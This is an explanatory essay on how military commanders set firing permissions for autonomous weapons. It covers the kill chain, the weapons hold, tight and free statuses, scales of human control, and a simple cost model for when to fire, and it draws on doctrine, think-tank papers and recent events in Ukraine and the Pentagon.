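# How Commanders Set Firing Permissions for Autonomous Forces, from "Never Fire" to "Anything That Moves in This Area"

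## Who decides to fire, and how that changes when the shooter is a machine

A firing permission is a standing order that sets out what a military force may attack, where, when, on what evidence and with whose confirmation. Commanders have long given such orders to riflemen, gun crews and pilots, who then judge whether a particular person or vehicle falls within the order. Some weapons can now search an area with their own sensors and attack whatever matches a stored description, without anyone choosing the particular target. A commander who sends out such a weapon sets the permission beforehand but never approves the individual shot. Soldiers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much control that leaves to humans.

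### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain, and the American armed forces usually list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A person or machine has to detect an object, track it, identify it, decide to attack it, fire, and then assess the result. The first steps on the list go back to General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that forces would soon be able to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". The last two came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

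A strike on Baghdad on 7 April 2003 illustrates the timing. According to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), observers supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood there at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Most of that hour passed before the aircraft turned, presumably in reporting, checking and deciding. The bombs did not kill Hussein, whom American soldiers captured that December. Even a quick strike can start from a sighting that is wrong or out of date.

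A soldier with a rifle performs every step in person. The operator of a remotely piloted drone does the same work through a camera and a radio link. Software may help to fly the aircraft or mark objects on the screen, but the operator identifies the target and fires. With a homing torpedo, the crew and the weapon divide the steps. An aircrew finds a submarine, decides to attack it and drops the torpedo, which then uses hydrophones (underwater microphones) to home in on the submarine's noise.

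With an autonomous weapon, no person chooses the particular target. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. An October 2026 explainer in Outlook India describes how sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile, the pattern that the machine treats as a target. The person who activates the weapon may not know which object it will strike or when.

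| Step | Rifle | Remotely piloted drone | Homing torpedo | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Soldier | Operator, through the camera | Aircrew, then the torpedo's hydrophones | Weapon's sensors |
| Track | Soldier | Operator, often with software | Torpedo, after release | Weapon |
| Identify | Soldier | Operator | Aircrew, before release | Weapon, against a profile that people chose |
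| Decide | Soldier, within orders | Operator or a superior | Aircrew | Commander in advance, for a class of targets; weapon selects the particular one |
| Fire | Soldier | Operator | Aircrew release it; torpedo completes the attack | Person activates it; weapon attacks |
| Assess | Soldier | Operator, through the camera | Aircrew | People, if they can observe the result |

The last two columns differ in whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon. A person does so with the torpedo, but an autonomous weapon selects a target itself after a person activates it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, draws this distinction in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

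The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the group of vehicles to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a more difficult hypothetical case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful whether a person has still chosen the targets, and American policy does not specify how tightly bounded a "group" must be.

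Autonomy is also distinct from artificial intelligence. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats autonomy as a capability and AI as a technology that enables it. A drone may use AI to navigate through jamming while an operator picks every target. In 1979, the American CAPTOR sea mine could already select submarines by their sound, using the electronics of its day.

### Orders that already stand before the shot

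Even a soldier with a rifle decides whether to fire within limits that other people set earlier. Higher authorities issue rules of engagement, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, defines as directives on the circumstances and limits within which forces start or continue combat. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) explains that these rules may never permit what the law of war forbids, but a government can make them stricter than the law, for instance by accepting less harm to civilians than the law allows. Some countries treat the rules as binding commands and others as guidance, and some leave self-defence out of them.

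Rules of engagement leave commanders nearer the fight to assign missions and give tactical instructions, including permission to fire. These commanders can add restrictions but cannot permit fire that the rules forbid. For example, if the rules allow a force to attack enemy aircraft over a whole region, the local air-defence commander may still tell the missile batteries to fire only in one sector, and only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, until a friendly raid has returned. Armed forces abbreviate the most common permissions to a three-step code called the weapons control status.

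Commanding by general instruction is also an old practice. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) credits it to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted his commanders to work from general directives instead of detailed orders because the battlefield had grown too large. The reasons for delegating to machines are similar. But the Prussian method relied on officers who could judge when an order no longer fitted the situation. A machine relies on its settings and whatever its designers built in, so the permission and the target profile must already cover cases such as civilians walking into the area or a military-looking vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance.

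### The executive and the shooter

Battle management means directing a fight as it happens by tracking what is out there, assigning weapons to targets and changing the orders in force. In one form of it, called executive control, the person in charge sets permissions, watches what happens under them, and changes or withdraws them, but does not approve or fire each shot.

A rifleman has to judge whether the order allows him to shoot a particular man at a particular moment. An executive has to decide what class of objects the force may attack, over what area and for how long, before knowing which objects will turn up. A rifleman who misreads a situation makes one bad shot, but a badly drawn permission can cause the same bad shot in every encounter that fits it until somebody notices.

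The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships at close range since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), an operator normally controls the gun directly but switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track. The gun then engages them by itself. A commander has authorised its use to protect the ship, and the operator has decided that the situation calls for automatic fire, but neither chooses the individual targets.

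Policy determines how senior the executive should be. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, suggests that a division or joint task force could control the release of weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. He believes that reserving every such decision for the highest level would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon and limit its use.

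### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion sorts weapons by the part a person plays in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for approval before it attacks. A person is *on the loop* if the machine attacks by itself while somebody supervises and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if the machine attacks by itself and nobody can intervene. The wording varies between writers; these versions follow the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Simonetti and Tripodi quote.

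All three labels describe what a person can do after activation. They leave out what somebody permitted beforehand, which can matter more. Two American weapons in Work's CNAS paper would get the same label, because both would run with nobody in the loop, but the Pentagon fielded only the first. The CAPTOR mine lay anchored in deep water and would release a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the water it covered, and friendly submarine crews would know where the mines lay. LOCAAS, a flying munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search area or duration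 grew.

The labels can also make permissive firing rules look strict. An operator who approves each shot under an order to attack anything that moves is "in the loop", though the order hardly restrains him. A machine's label can also change without any change to its hardware. Just Security notes that the defence company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive described in 2023 a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on every target.

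Horowitz and Deveraux would both stop using "the loop" as a guide to policy. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on these weapons in 2023, objects that the word implies constant supervision, which even ordinary missiles do not get. Deveraux argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. This seems too strong, because the worry about LOCAAS was that nobody could call it off after launch. A data link would have solved that problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit. An account of control needs to cover both what somebody permitted and whether anybody can still stop the weapon.

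### From homing torpedoes to automatic defences

Machines have been taking over steps in the chain since the Second World War. The first mass-produced American example was the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed on the noise of German submarines and was first used in combat in May 1943. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a glide bomb that guided itself to ships by radar.

In air defence, machines took on battle management before they took over firing. The American military turned to automation partly because of Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, but more because of the prospect of atomic bombers over the United States. To defend the continent, it built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which began operating in the late 1950s. SAGE turned reports from radars around the edge of the country into tracks and showed its operators which defences were within range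 of an intruder. The operators then ordered the attack. Later, SAGE could send updates to the shooters without a person in between. The Navy began a smaller version for its task forces in 1956.

By the 1980s, Phalanx and the larger Aegis and Patriot missile defences could run the whole chain without anyone approving each shot. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, extended this to attack and could detect and destroy enemy radars. In the CNAS paper, Work concludes that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades. The cases he lists support a narrower conclusion, because most are munitions that homed on targets people had chosen, or defences that people supervised. A version of the Tomahawk missile that could search the sea for a ship was never used in combat, and LOCAAS never entered service, so the United States has little experience with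 weapons that search widely for their own targets.

### Why approving every shot is hard to keep in 2026

Jamming cuts the radio link that a distant operator uses to see the target and approve the attack. Both sides in Ukraine therefore have a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without the link. Russia deployed such a weapon, the V2U, in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that onboard software had then picked the exact target, apparently propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian commanders and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed the finding.

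The number of drones and targets is a separate difficulty. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the price of a one-way attack drone as low as $400 and Ukraine's 2025 budget for such drones at $2.8 billion, enough for millions of them. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate these targets, but exhausted analysts may begin to approve whatever the software proposes, which would make human approval mainly a formality.

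The need for speed is greatest in defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones under rules set in advance, without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Most systems in Ukraine still have an operator in or on the loop. This also applies to some interceptors, which the defence ministry described in June 2026: a person selects the target and gives the order, and the machine then completes the interception.

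American doctrine is moving towards having people monitor AI. The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people watch. According to the chapter, the speed of future war may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes present practice and does not specify where the loop begins.

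On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports. The project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The US Army wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, which leaves its commanders less than two years to work out what those machines may shoot at and who must give permission.

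## The scale of permissions, step by step

The American armed forces have a short code for telling a unit what it may shoot at. An air-defence commander announces "weapons hold", "weapons tight" or "weapons free", and each crew knows how much evidence it needs before it fires. The armed forces wrote this code for human crews, and it covers only some of the orders a commander could give a machine.

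### The three official statuses

The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, defines each status by what a unit may engage. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to. Under weapons tight, it may engage only drones it has identified as hostile according to the rules of engagement. Under weapons free, it may engage any drone it has not positively identified as friendly. The Army issued a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.8* (2016), a manual on air defence, gives the same three definitions for air threats in general.

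The Army allows commanders to set a separate status for each weapon system, volume of airspace or type of aircraft. A brigade could be weapons free against drones, weapons tight against helicopters and weapons hold against jets at the same time.

The status is also only one of the controls on a crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists it as a battle management tool alongside air defence warnings, which grade how probable an attack is, and fire control orders, which start or stop particular engagements. Fire control orders apply whatever the status, so even under weapons free, a headquarters can order "hold fire" on one aircraft. The crew must then divert or destroy any missile already on its way, if technically possible.

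The right of self-defence overrides all of these permission levels. A human unit may defend itself, and other forces nearby, against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. Someone has to define this exception for a machine. A drone has no life to protect, and it is not obvious that it should be allowed to kill people to save itself. It might also be guarding soldiers, and the U.S. Air Force notes that the right to self-defence may or may not include defending others, depending on the instructions in force. Unless the order settles these points, a machine under weapons hold may still open fire without asking anyone.

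### Eight steps from "never fire" to "anything that moves"

"Never fire" and "anything that moves" are not official statuses. "Never fire" is stricter than weapons hold because it removes the right of self-defence, which American doctrine regards as inherent in every human unit. "Anything that moves" is broader than weapons free, which still forbids firing on whatever the crew has identified as friendly. Between these extremes, commanders can give orders that the three official statuses do not express, such as an order to attack one particular ship.

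| Permission | What people have decided | What they leave to the machine | Evidence it needs to fire | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | The machine will not attack | Detecting, tracking, reporting | No evidence is enough | It does not fire |
| Weapons hold | What counts as self-defence; any other attack, by specific order | Self-defence, if the order allows it | A hostile act or clear hostile intent, or an order | It waits for an order |
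| A person confirms each target | Where to search and what to look for, then each attack | Finding and proposing targets; attacking after approval | Enough to satisfy the person | The person withholds approval |
| One named target | Which particular object to attack | Finding it and choosing the moment | A match with that object | It does not fire |
| Weapons tight | What counts as hostile | Identifying hostile objects and attacking them | Positive identification as hostile | It does not fire |
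| A listed class of target inside a marked area and time | The class, the boundary and the end time | Choosing individual targets | A match with the class, inside the limits | It does not fire |
| Weapons free | What counts as friendly | Attacking anything else | No positive identification as friendly | It may fire |
| Anything that moves in the area | The boundary | Attacking whatever it detects | Movement inside the boundary | It fires, because identity does not matter |

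Some neighbouring steps are similar. With confirmation, a person looks at each target shortly before the attack, though a computer may have picked it out. With a named target, a person has chosen it without a computer's help, but possibly hours earlier, and the target may have changed since. A ship that was loading missiles in the morning could be taking on wounded sailors by the afternoon.

Under weapons tight, the machine needs evidence that an object is hostile, while under the listed class it needs evidence only that the object is, for example, a tank. The commander relies on the boundary to ensure that any tank inside it belongs to the enemy. If a friendly tank crosses the boundary by mistake, it still matches the class, so the machine could fire on it.

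### Where the burden of proof moves

At every step up to and including the listed class, a machine may attack only what it has identified as hostile. Weapons free also lets it attack targets it cannot identify, as long as it has not identified them as friendly.

Suppose an air-defence unit is tracking 100 drones, of which 40 are hostile and 60 are its own. Its equipment correctly identifies 25 of the hostile drones and 50 of the friendly ones, leaving 25 unknown. Under weapons tight, the unit fires only at the 25 drones identified as hostile, and the other 15 hostile drones get through. Under weapons free, it fires at the 50 drones not identified as friendly, which include all 40 hostile drones and ten of its own. The equipment performs equally well in both cases, but the permission determines whether the failure to identify some drones harms the people the unit is defending or the owners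 of the drones it could not recognise.

The unknown group can be large because, as the U.S. Army warns, many friendly drones cannot answer an electronic query about which side they are on, and some look identical to enemy ones. The problem is worse on the ground. *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the Army's manual for infantry platoons, lets a leader under weapons free fire on something unidentified if it does not answer as a friend would, but a civilian lorry has no equipment for answering. The definition of weapons free mentions only friends, so neutral ships, airliners and civilians must be protected by the rules of engagement above it and by the crew's judgment.

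Breakdowns also have opposite effects under weapons tight and weapons free. A machine under weapons tight stops attacking if it loses the sensor that recognises enemy vehicles, whereas one under weapons free treats everything in range as a permitted target if it loses the receiver that recognises friends.

But weapons tight can be more permissive than it sounds. Air defenders prefer positive identification, but when they lack it they use what the U.S. Army calls procedural identification, which separates airspace users by place, altitude, heading and time. The commander's criteria for calling an aircraft hostile may also include its speed, altitude and heading. An aircraft that strays from the agreed corridor could therefore count as hostile even though nobody has recognised it as an enemy type. A commander can make weapons tight more permissive by widening those criteria, without announcing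 a new status.

### Whether the code already works for machines

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues in *Machines Under Command* (The American Mind, reprinted by The Blaze in 2026) that this code already answers the hardest questions about autonomous weapons. He points out that commanders exercise their judgment over human soldiers by choosing a status that suits the mission, the threat and the surroundings, not by approving every shot. In his view, the objection that a machine cannot tell a fighter from a bystander matters only where that is difficult, and there the commander can choose a stricter status.

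His two examples are the Taiwan Strait and central Tehran. In a declared conflict zone in the strait, he expects little civilian traffic and large, unmistakable warships, while enemy missiles might arrive too fast for a human operator to react. He would accept weapons free or weapons tight there. In Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he would put the same machine under weapons hold. He wants military doctrine to require the responsible commander to set the status, and to allow the most permissive statuses only where targets are easy to tell apart. The public could then judge a decision "with a name and an owner." He answers those who would not trust commanders with such decisions by arguing that the country already trusts them to make the same decisions about human crews.

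*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that one could even view individual human combatants as "autonomous weapon systems", and armies have long managed them through general orders. Forces have also used the code of firing permissions with partly automatic weapons for years. The Patriot and THAAD missile defences have a fire control order, "engage hold", which stops the system from attacking a specified target while in automatic mode.

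Each status permits human crews to fire but does not require them to. A crew under weapons free may see an unidentified aircraft losing height with smoke coming from one engine and decide to wait. For a machine with the same setting, the permission works as an instruction to fire, unless someone foresaw the case and wrote an exception.

The crew also provides safeguards that do not appear in the three definitions. Soldiers can refuse a plainly unlawful order. According to the U.S. Army, any soldier in an infantry platoon can end a fire command for any reason. In an air-defence unit, anyone who detects an unsafe condition can order "stop fire". Replacing the crew with a machine removes these checks, even if the commander announces the same status. A crew has some chance of noticing a situation that its orders did not cover, although it does not always catch a mistake. During the invasion of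 Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

Both of Thibeau's example orders would need extra terms before a machine could carry them out as he intends. He could reply that he allows permissive statuses only where there is little to foresee, but in the strait he also limits attacks to "surface combatants" with a certain signature inside a declared zone. Weapons free, as the Army defines it, would also cover a fishing boat that nobody had identified as friendly. In his Tehran example, he describes weapons hold as requiring a human to authorise each engagement, which leaves out the self-defence exception in his definition earlier in the article.

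His claim about responsibility is stronger. The commander who chooses the status is responsible for that choice, whoever or whatever fires. But a commander can usually judge how well a trained crew will recognise targets, and may have little idea how often new software will misidentify them. Holding the commander responsible would be fairer and more useful if somebody had first measured the software's error rate in similar conditions and explained it to the commander.

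### Sharkey's levels and Deveraux's pillars

Other writers grade weapons by what the human does, which gives a different order. The roboticist Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want strict limits on these weapons. His paper for a 2018 UN meeting, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines.

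| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if there is real deliberation |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

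Sharkey objects even to level 3, where no attack happens without a person's approval, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, also deny that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without real awareness, amounts to human control.

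Sharkey's levels can reverse the order of the middle steps of the eight-step scale. A commander could meet the conditions of level 1 by studying one ship, naming it as the target and watching it until the attack. A tired operator who approves a computer's suggestions one after another is at level 3. By Sharkey's standard, naming the target then involves more control than confirming it, even though the operator who confirms it does so seconds before the shot. The order reverses again if the commander names the ship and then loses sight of it, because level 1 requires full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack and a quick way to call off the attack.

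Sharkey's scale separates the stricter arrangements well but groups the permissive ones together. Weapons tight, weapons free and "anything that moves" all fall into level 5 if nobody can intervene. That may not matter to someone who wants to prohibit the whole level, but a commander who is going to use such a weapon needs to distinguish between attacking identified missile launchers and attacking every vehicle on a road.

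In a later paper for the same committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept five levels but tied them to circumstances through "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level of control that the law would require. Thibeau also wants control to vary with the surroundings, but he disagrees with them about who should decide. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, a separate article by Amoroso and Tamburrini, would require a high level of control by default and allow exceptions only where states have agreed on them internationally. Thibeau would leave the choice to the responsible commander, within national doctrine. His approach can adapt to a battle within minutes, but it lets commanders grant exceptions that they themselves need to win.

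Brennan Deveraux's framework for the US Army War College uses four "pillars" rather than a scale to govern the use of autonomous weapons, and applies them to three kinds of mission. Certification means training people specifically for these weapons, with a formal qualification for operators and one organisation in charge of the doctrine. Authority sets which commanders may release which weapons. Restrictions limit each mission. Accountability covers what happens after a mistake, including mandatory investigation and perhaps a shared database of mishaps like the one military aviation keeps.

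The first and last of these fill some gaps in the weapons control status. The status sets how much evidence a unit needs before firing, but it does not ensure that the commander understands the machine or that other units hear about its errors. Deveraux also proposes that staffs complete a checklist before launch, covering the flight paths, the areas where the machine may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Staffs could then narrow the permitted targets further for each phase of the operation.

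On restrictions, Deveraux faces the same choice as a commander deciding between weapons tight and weapons free. The Pentagon could allow attacks only on a short list of distinctive military targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. Or it could forbid certain targets, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and leave the rest to commanders. Deveraux prefers the second approach because a short list would make the weapons less useful. But any target the Pentagon didn't think to forbid would remain open to attack, subject to whatever limits the commander adds.

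### Why a single line misleads

It is common to describe autonomy as a spectrum, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that this view is generally accepted. A spectrum is still a single line, though, and a firing permission can be strict in one respect and loose in another. At least six things can vary separately:

- **Target:** what the force may attack, and how sure it must be.
- **Place:** the size of the area and what else is in it.
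- **Time:** when the permission starts and when it runs out.
- **Number of attacks:** how many times the force may fire before it has to ask again.
- **Confirmation:** whether a person approves each attack.
- **Recall:** whether anybody can withdraw the permission once the machine has left.

People with very different aims have arrived at parts of this list. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. According to Deveraux, a UN group of government experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target as well as the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, calls for legal duties to control the time, duration and location of use. It would also prohibit any system that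 targets people, however narrow the limits on time or place.

The ranking can flip, as in this example with two orders. In one, a commander sends armed drones to hunt vehicles for one hour. Nobody confirms the individual attacks, but a supervisor can recall the drones at any time.

- Order A permits attacks on any vehicle that the drones have not positively identified as friendly, within one square kilometre around a bridge.
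- Order B permits attacks only on vehicles that the drones have positively identified as enemy tanks, anywhere within 400 square kilometres.

Order B can lead to more attacks on civilian vehicles than Order A, even though B is weapons tight on the official scale and A is weapons free. B restricts targets more tightly but covers a much larger area. Suppose that two civilian vehicles pass through each square kilometre during the hour, and that none of them can show that it is friendly. Under Order A, the drones attack both vehicles that come near the bridge. Under Order B, they encounter 800 civilian vehicles and attack eight of them, if their software mistakes one in 100 for a tank and they carry enough munitions.

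Order B puts fewer civilians at risk only if the software makes this mistake with fewer than one vehicle in 400, which is the ratio of the two areas. If the larger area contains a town, the error rate must be even lower. Order A still exposes every civilian who drives up to the bridge to attack, so rules of engagement should forbid it wherever a commander expects civilians. A commander can tell little about the likely harm of a "weapons tight" order without knowing the size of the area and the software's error rate.

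A limit on the number of attacks would change the comparison again. If Order B allowed only two attacks before the drones needed further permission, they could hit at most two civilian vehicles, however poor the software was. The limit would also cap the number of real tanks they could destroy, so a commander facing an armoured brigade might refuse it.

A permission can end when its time runs out or when a commander recalls it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design that treats the two separately. The machine carries its mission authority with it, and while it is out of contact, that authority lapses at limits set in the mission plan. If a commander revokes the authority early, the revocation takes effect only when the link returns. Commanders can use a recall to respond to events they didn't foresee when they set the expiry time, but only while the machine can receive it. Where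 jamming is likely, a permission that expires after 20 minutes and cannot be recalled may be safer than one that lasts 12 hours and can be.

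## Choosing a permission for the situation

A commander setting a firing permission risks either letting an enemy through or attacking the wrong person or object. Which mistake is worse depends on where the force is, what threatens it and whether anyone can reach the machines after they have left.

### What a commander weighs

The number of civilians in the area matters most, and it can change during a mission. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that a longer mission leaves more time for civilians to enter the area or for soldiers to surrender. They would therefore give a weapon on a long mission a narrower target profile and a smaller area.

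Some targets are much easier to identify than others. Few things look like a tank, but many military lorries look like civilian ones. People are the hardest case, because a fighter who surrenders gains legal protection at once, and a heat sensor may not detect the change. Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people would probably always need a human to supervise them or approve each attack, whereas weapons aimed at equipment might do without one in a few narrow circumstances. Even a distinctive target can be near civilians. Michael Horowitz told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that a missile built to home in on radars will attack one even if it is on top of a school or hospital.

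Time and communications determine how much a person can do after launch. A ship's crew facing many incoming missiles has no time to study each one, but a crew planning an air strike in undefended airspace usually has time to study its targets. Where people cannot keep up, or where the enemy is likely to jam the communications link, Boulanin and colleagues would compensate for the lost supervision by setting tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

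The last consideration is what happens if a threat gets through. Deveraux argues that soldiers need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overwhelming their position than when they plan a strike where civilians may be present. He adds that this is already true of artillery.

### A threshold for firing

A simple model puts these considerations together. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful hostile target, M the cost of letting a hostile one through, and W the cost of striking a wrong one. A force that holds its fire pays M if the object is hostile, which comes to pM on average. A force that fires pays W if the object is not a lawful target, or (1 − p)W on average. Firing is the cheaper choice when

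pM > (1 − p)W

Rearranging this gives the threshold that p has to exceed:

p* = W/(W + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from firing wrongly to the harm from holding fire wrongly. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, and the force should fire at anything more likely than not to be hostile.

The numbers in the next two cases are illustrative. In the first, a ship is under missile attack. A missile that gets through could kill much of the crew, so M is 50. The most likely wrong targets are decoys and stray drones, so W is only 10. The threshold is 10/60, or about 0.17, so the ship should fire even at an object with only a one in five chance of being a missile.

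In the second case, a machine is watching a city street for armed men. One who slips away can do limited harm, so M is 1, but W is 20 because the wrong target would be a civilian. The threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Even if the machine is 90 per cent sure, firing does an average harm of 2, compared with 0.9 for holding fire.

Something close to weapons free would suit the ship, because many unidentified objects will exceed 0.17. The street needs either weapons tight with a strict identification standard or weapons hold.

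A low threshold means accepting many mistakes. Of the objects that only just exceed 0.17, about five in six are not hostile. That may be tolerable if they are decoys, but some could be airliners. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 civilians on board. Robert Work's CNAS paper attributes the shootdown to cognitive overload among the ship's commanders, who faced several threats at once near a commercial airway. If an unidentified aircraft might be an airliner, W is far more than 10. With W at 500 and M still at 50, the probability that the aircraft is hostile would have to reach 91 per cent before the ship fired.

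### The option of asking a human

A commander can also tell the machine to ask a person before it fires. Suppose the person always answers correctly, and let d be the probability that a hostile object does its damage before the answer arrives. The average loss from asking is then pdM, and firing without asking leads to a smaller average loss only if p exceeds W/(W + dM).

| Case | Nobody to ask | Answer comes too late 1 time in 10 (d = 0.1) | Too late half the time (d = 0.5) | Always too late (d = 1) |
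|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| City street | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If a missile is seconds away, the ship gains nothing by asking because no answer will arrive in time. If the threat is slower and nine answers in ten arrive in time, the ship should ask about anything it is less than two-thirds sure of. On the street, the machine should almost always ask before firing.

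These figures overstate the value of asking, because each question takes up operators' attention, which The Cipher Brief describes as already overstretched in Ukraine. Operators also give wrong answers. Work cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that human operators made most of those errors. An operator who approves every request delays the attack without preventing any mistakes.

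### What the model leaves out

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In the same article, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replied that a sole focus on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. Their dispute is largely about the size of W. Lowering W from 20 to 1 in the street case would reduce the threshold from 0.95 to 0.5, even though the machine and the street would be the same. Commanders are also constantly tempted to set W too low, because their own soldiers suffer most of the harm counted in M, while strangers suffer most of the harm counted in W.

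The probability p is often unknown as well. A machine may give a confidence score of 95 per cent that an object is a tank, but it may not be right 95 per cent of the time in a place unlike those where its designers tested it. The true figure also depends on how many of the vehicles in the area are civilian. Even a real tank may not be a lawful target, for instance if its crew is surrendering.

Finally, if M is large enough, the formula favours firing at almost anything, but the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the advantage and has its own rule for cases of doubt. It lets commanders weigh civilian deaths against military gain only when the deaths are incidental to an attack on a lawful target. A commander can use the model to compare options that are already lawful, but not to determine which options are lawful.

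### Open sea and city street

At sea, a large warship is usually easy to tell from other objects, so p tends to be close to 0 or 1 and the exact threshold makes little difference. In a city, p is in between for many people and vehicles, and the threshold is high because so many of them are civilian.

Commanders can also do more at sea than on land to keep civilians away. Boulanin and colleagues note that a navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft. On land, a force can put up barriers and warning signs, but these are unlikely to clear a populated area.

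Ramos (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but opposes them in close combat on the ground. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from the surroundings and the child's behaviour, and he doubts that software can do the same.

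Battlefields that look empty on a map usually have civilians or friendly forces in or above them. The Vincennes was at sea, but airliners were passing overhead. An exclusion zone keeps out only those who know about it and are able to comply. Planners had to allow for friendly submarines even in the deep water meant for CAPTOR mines.

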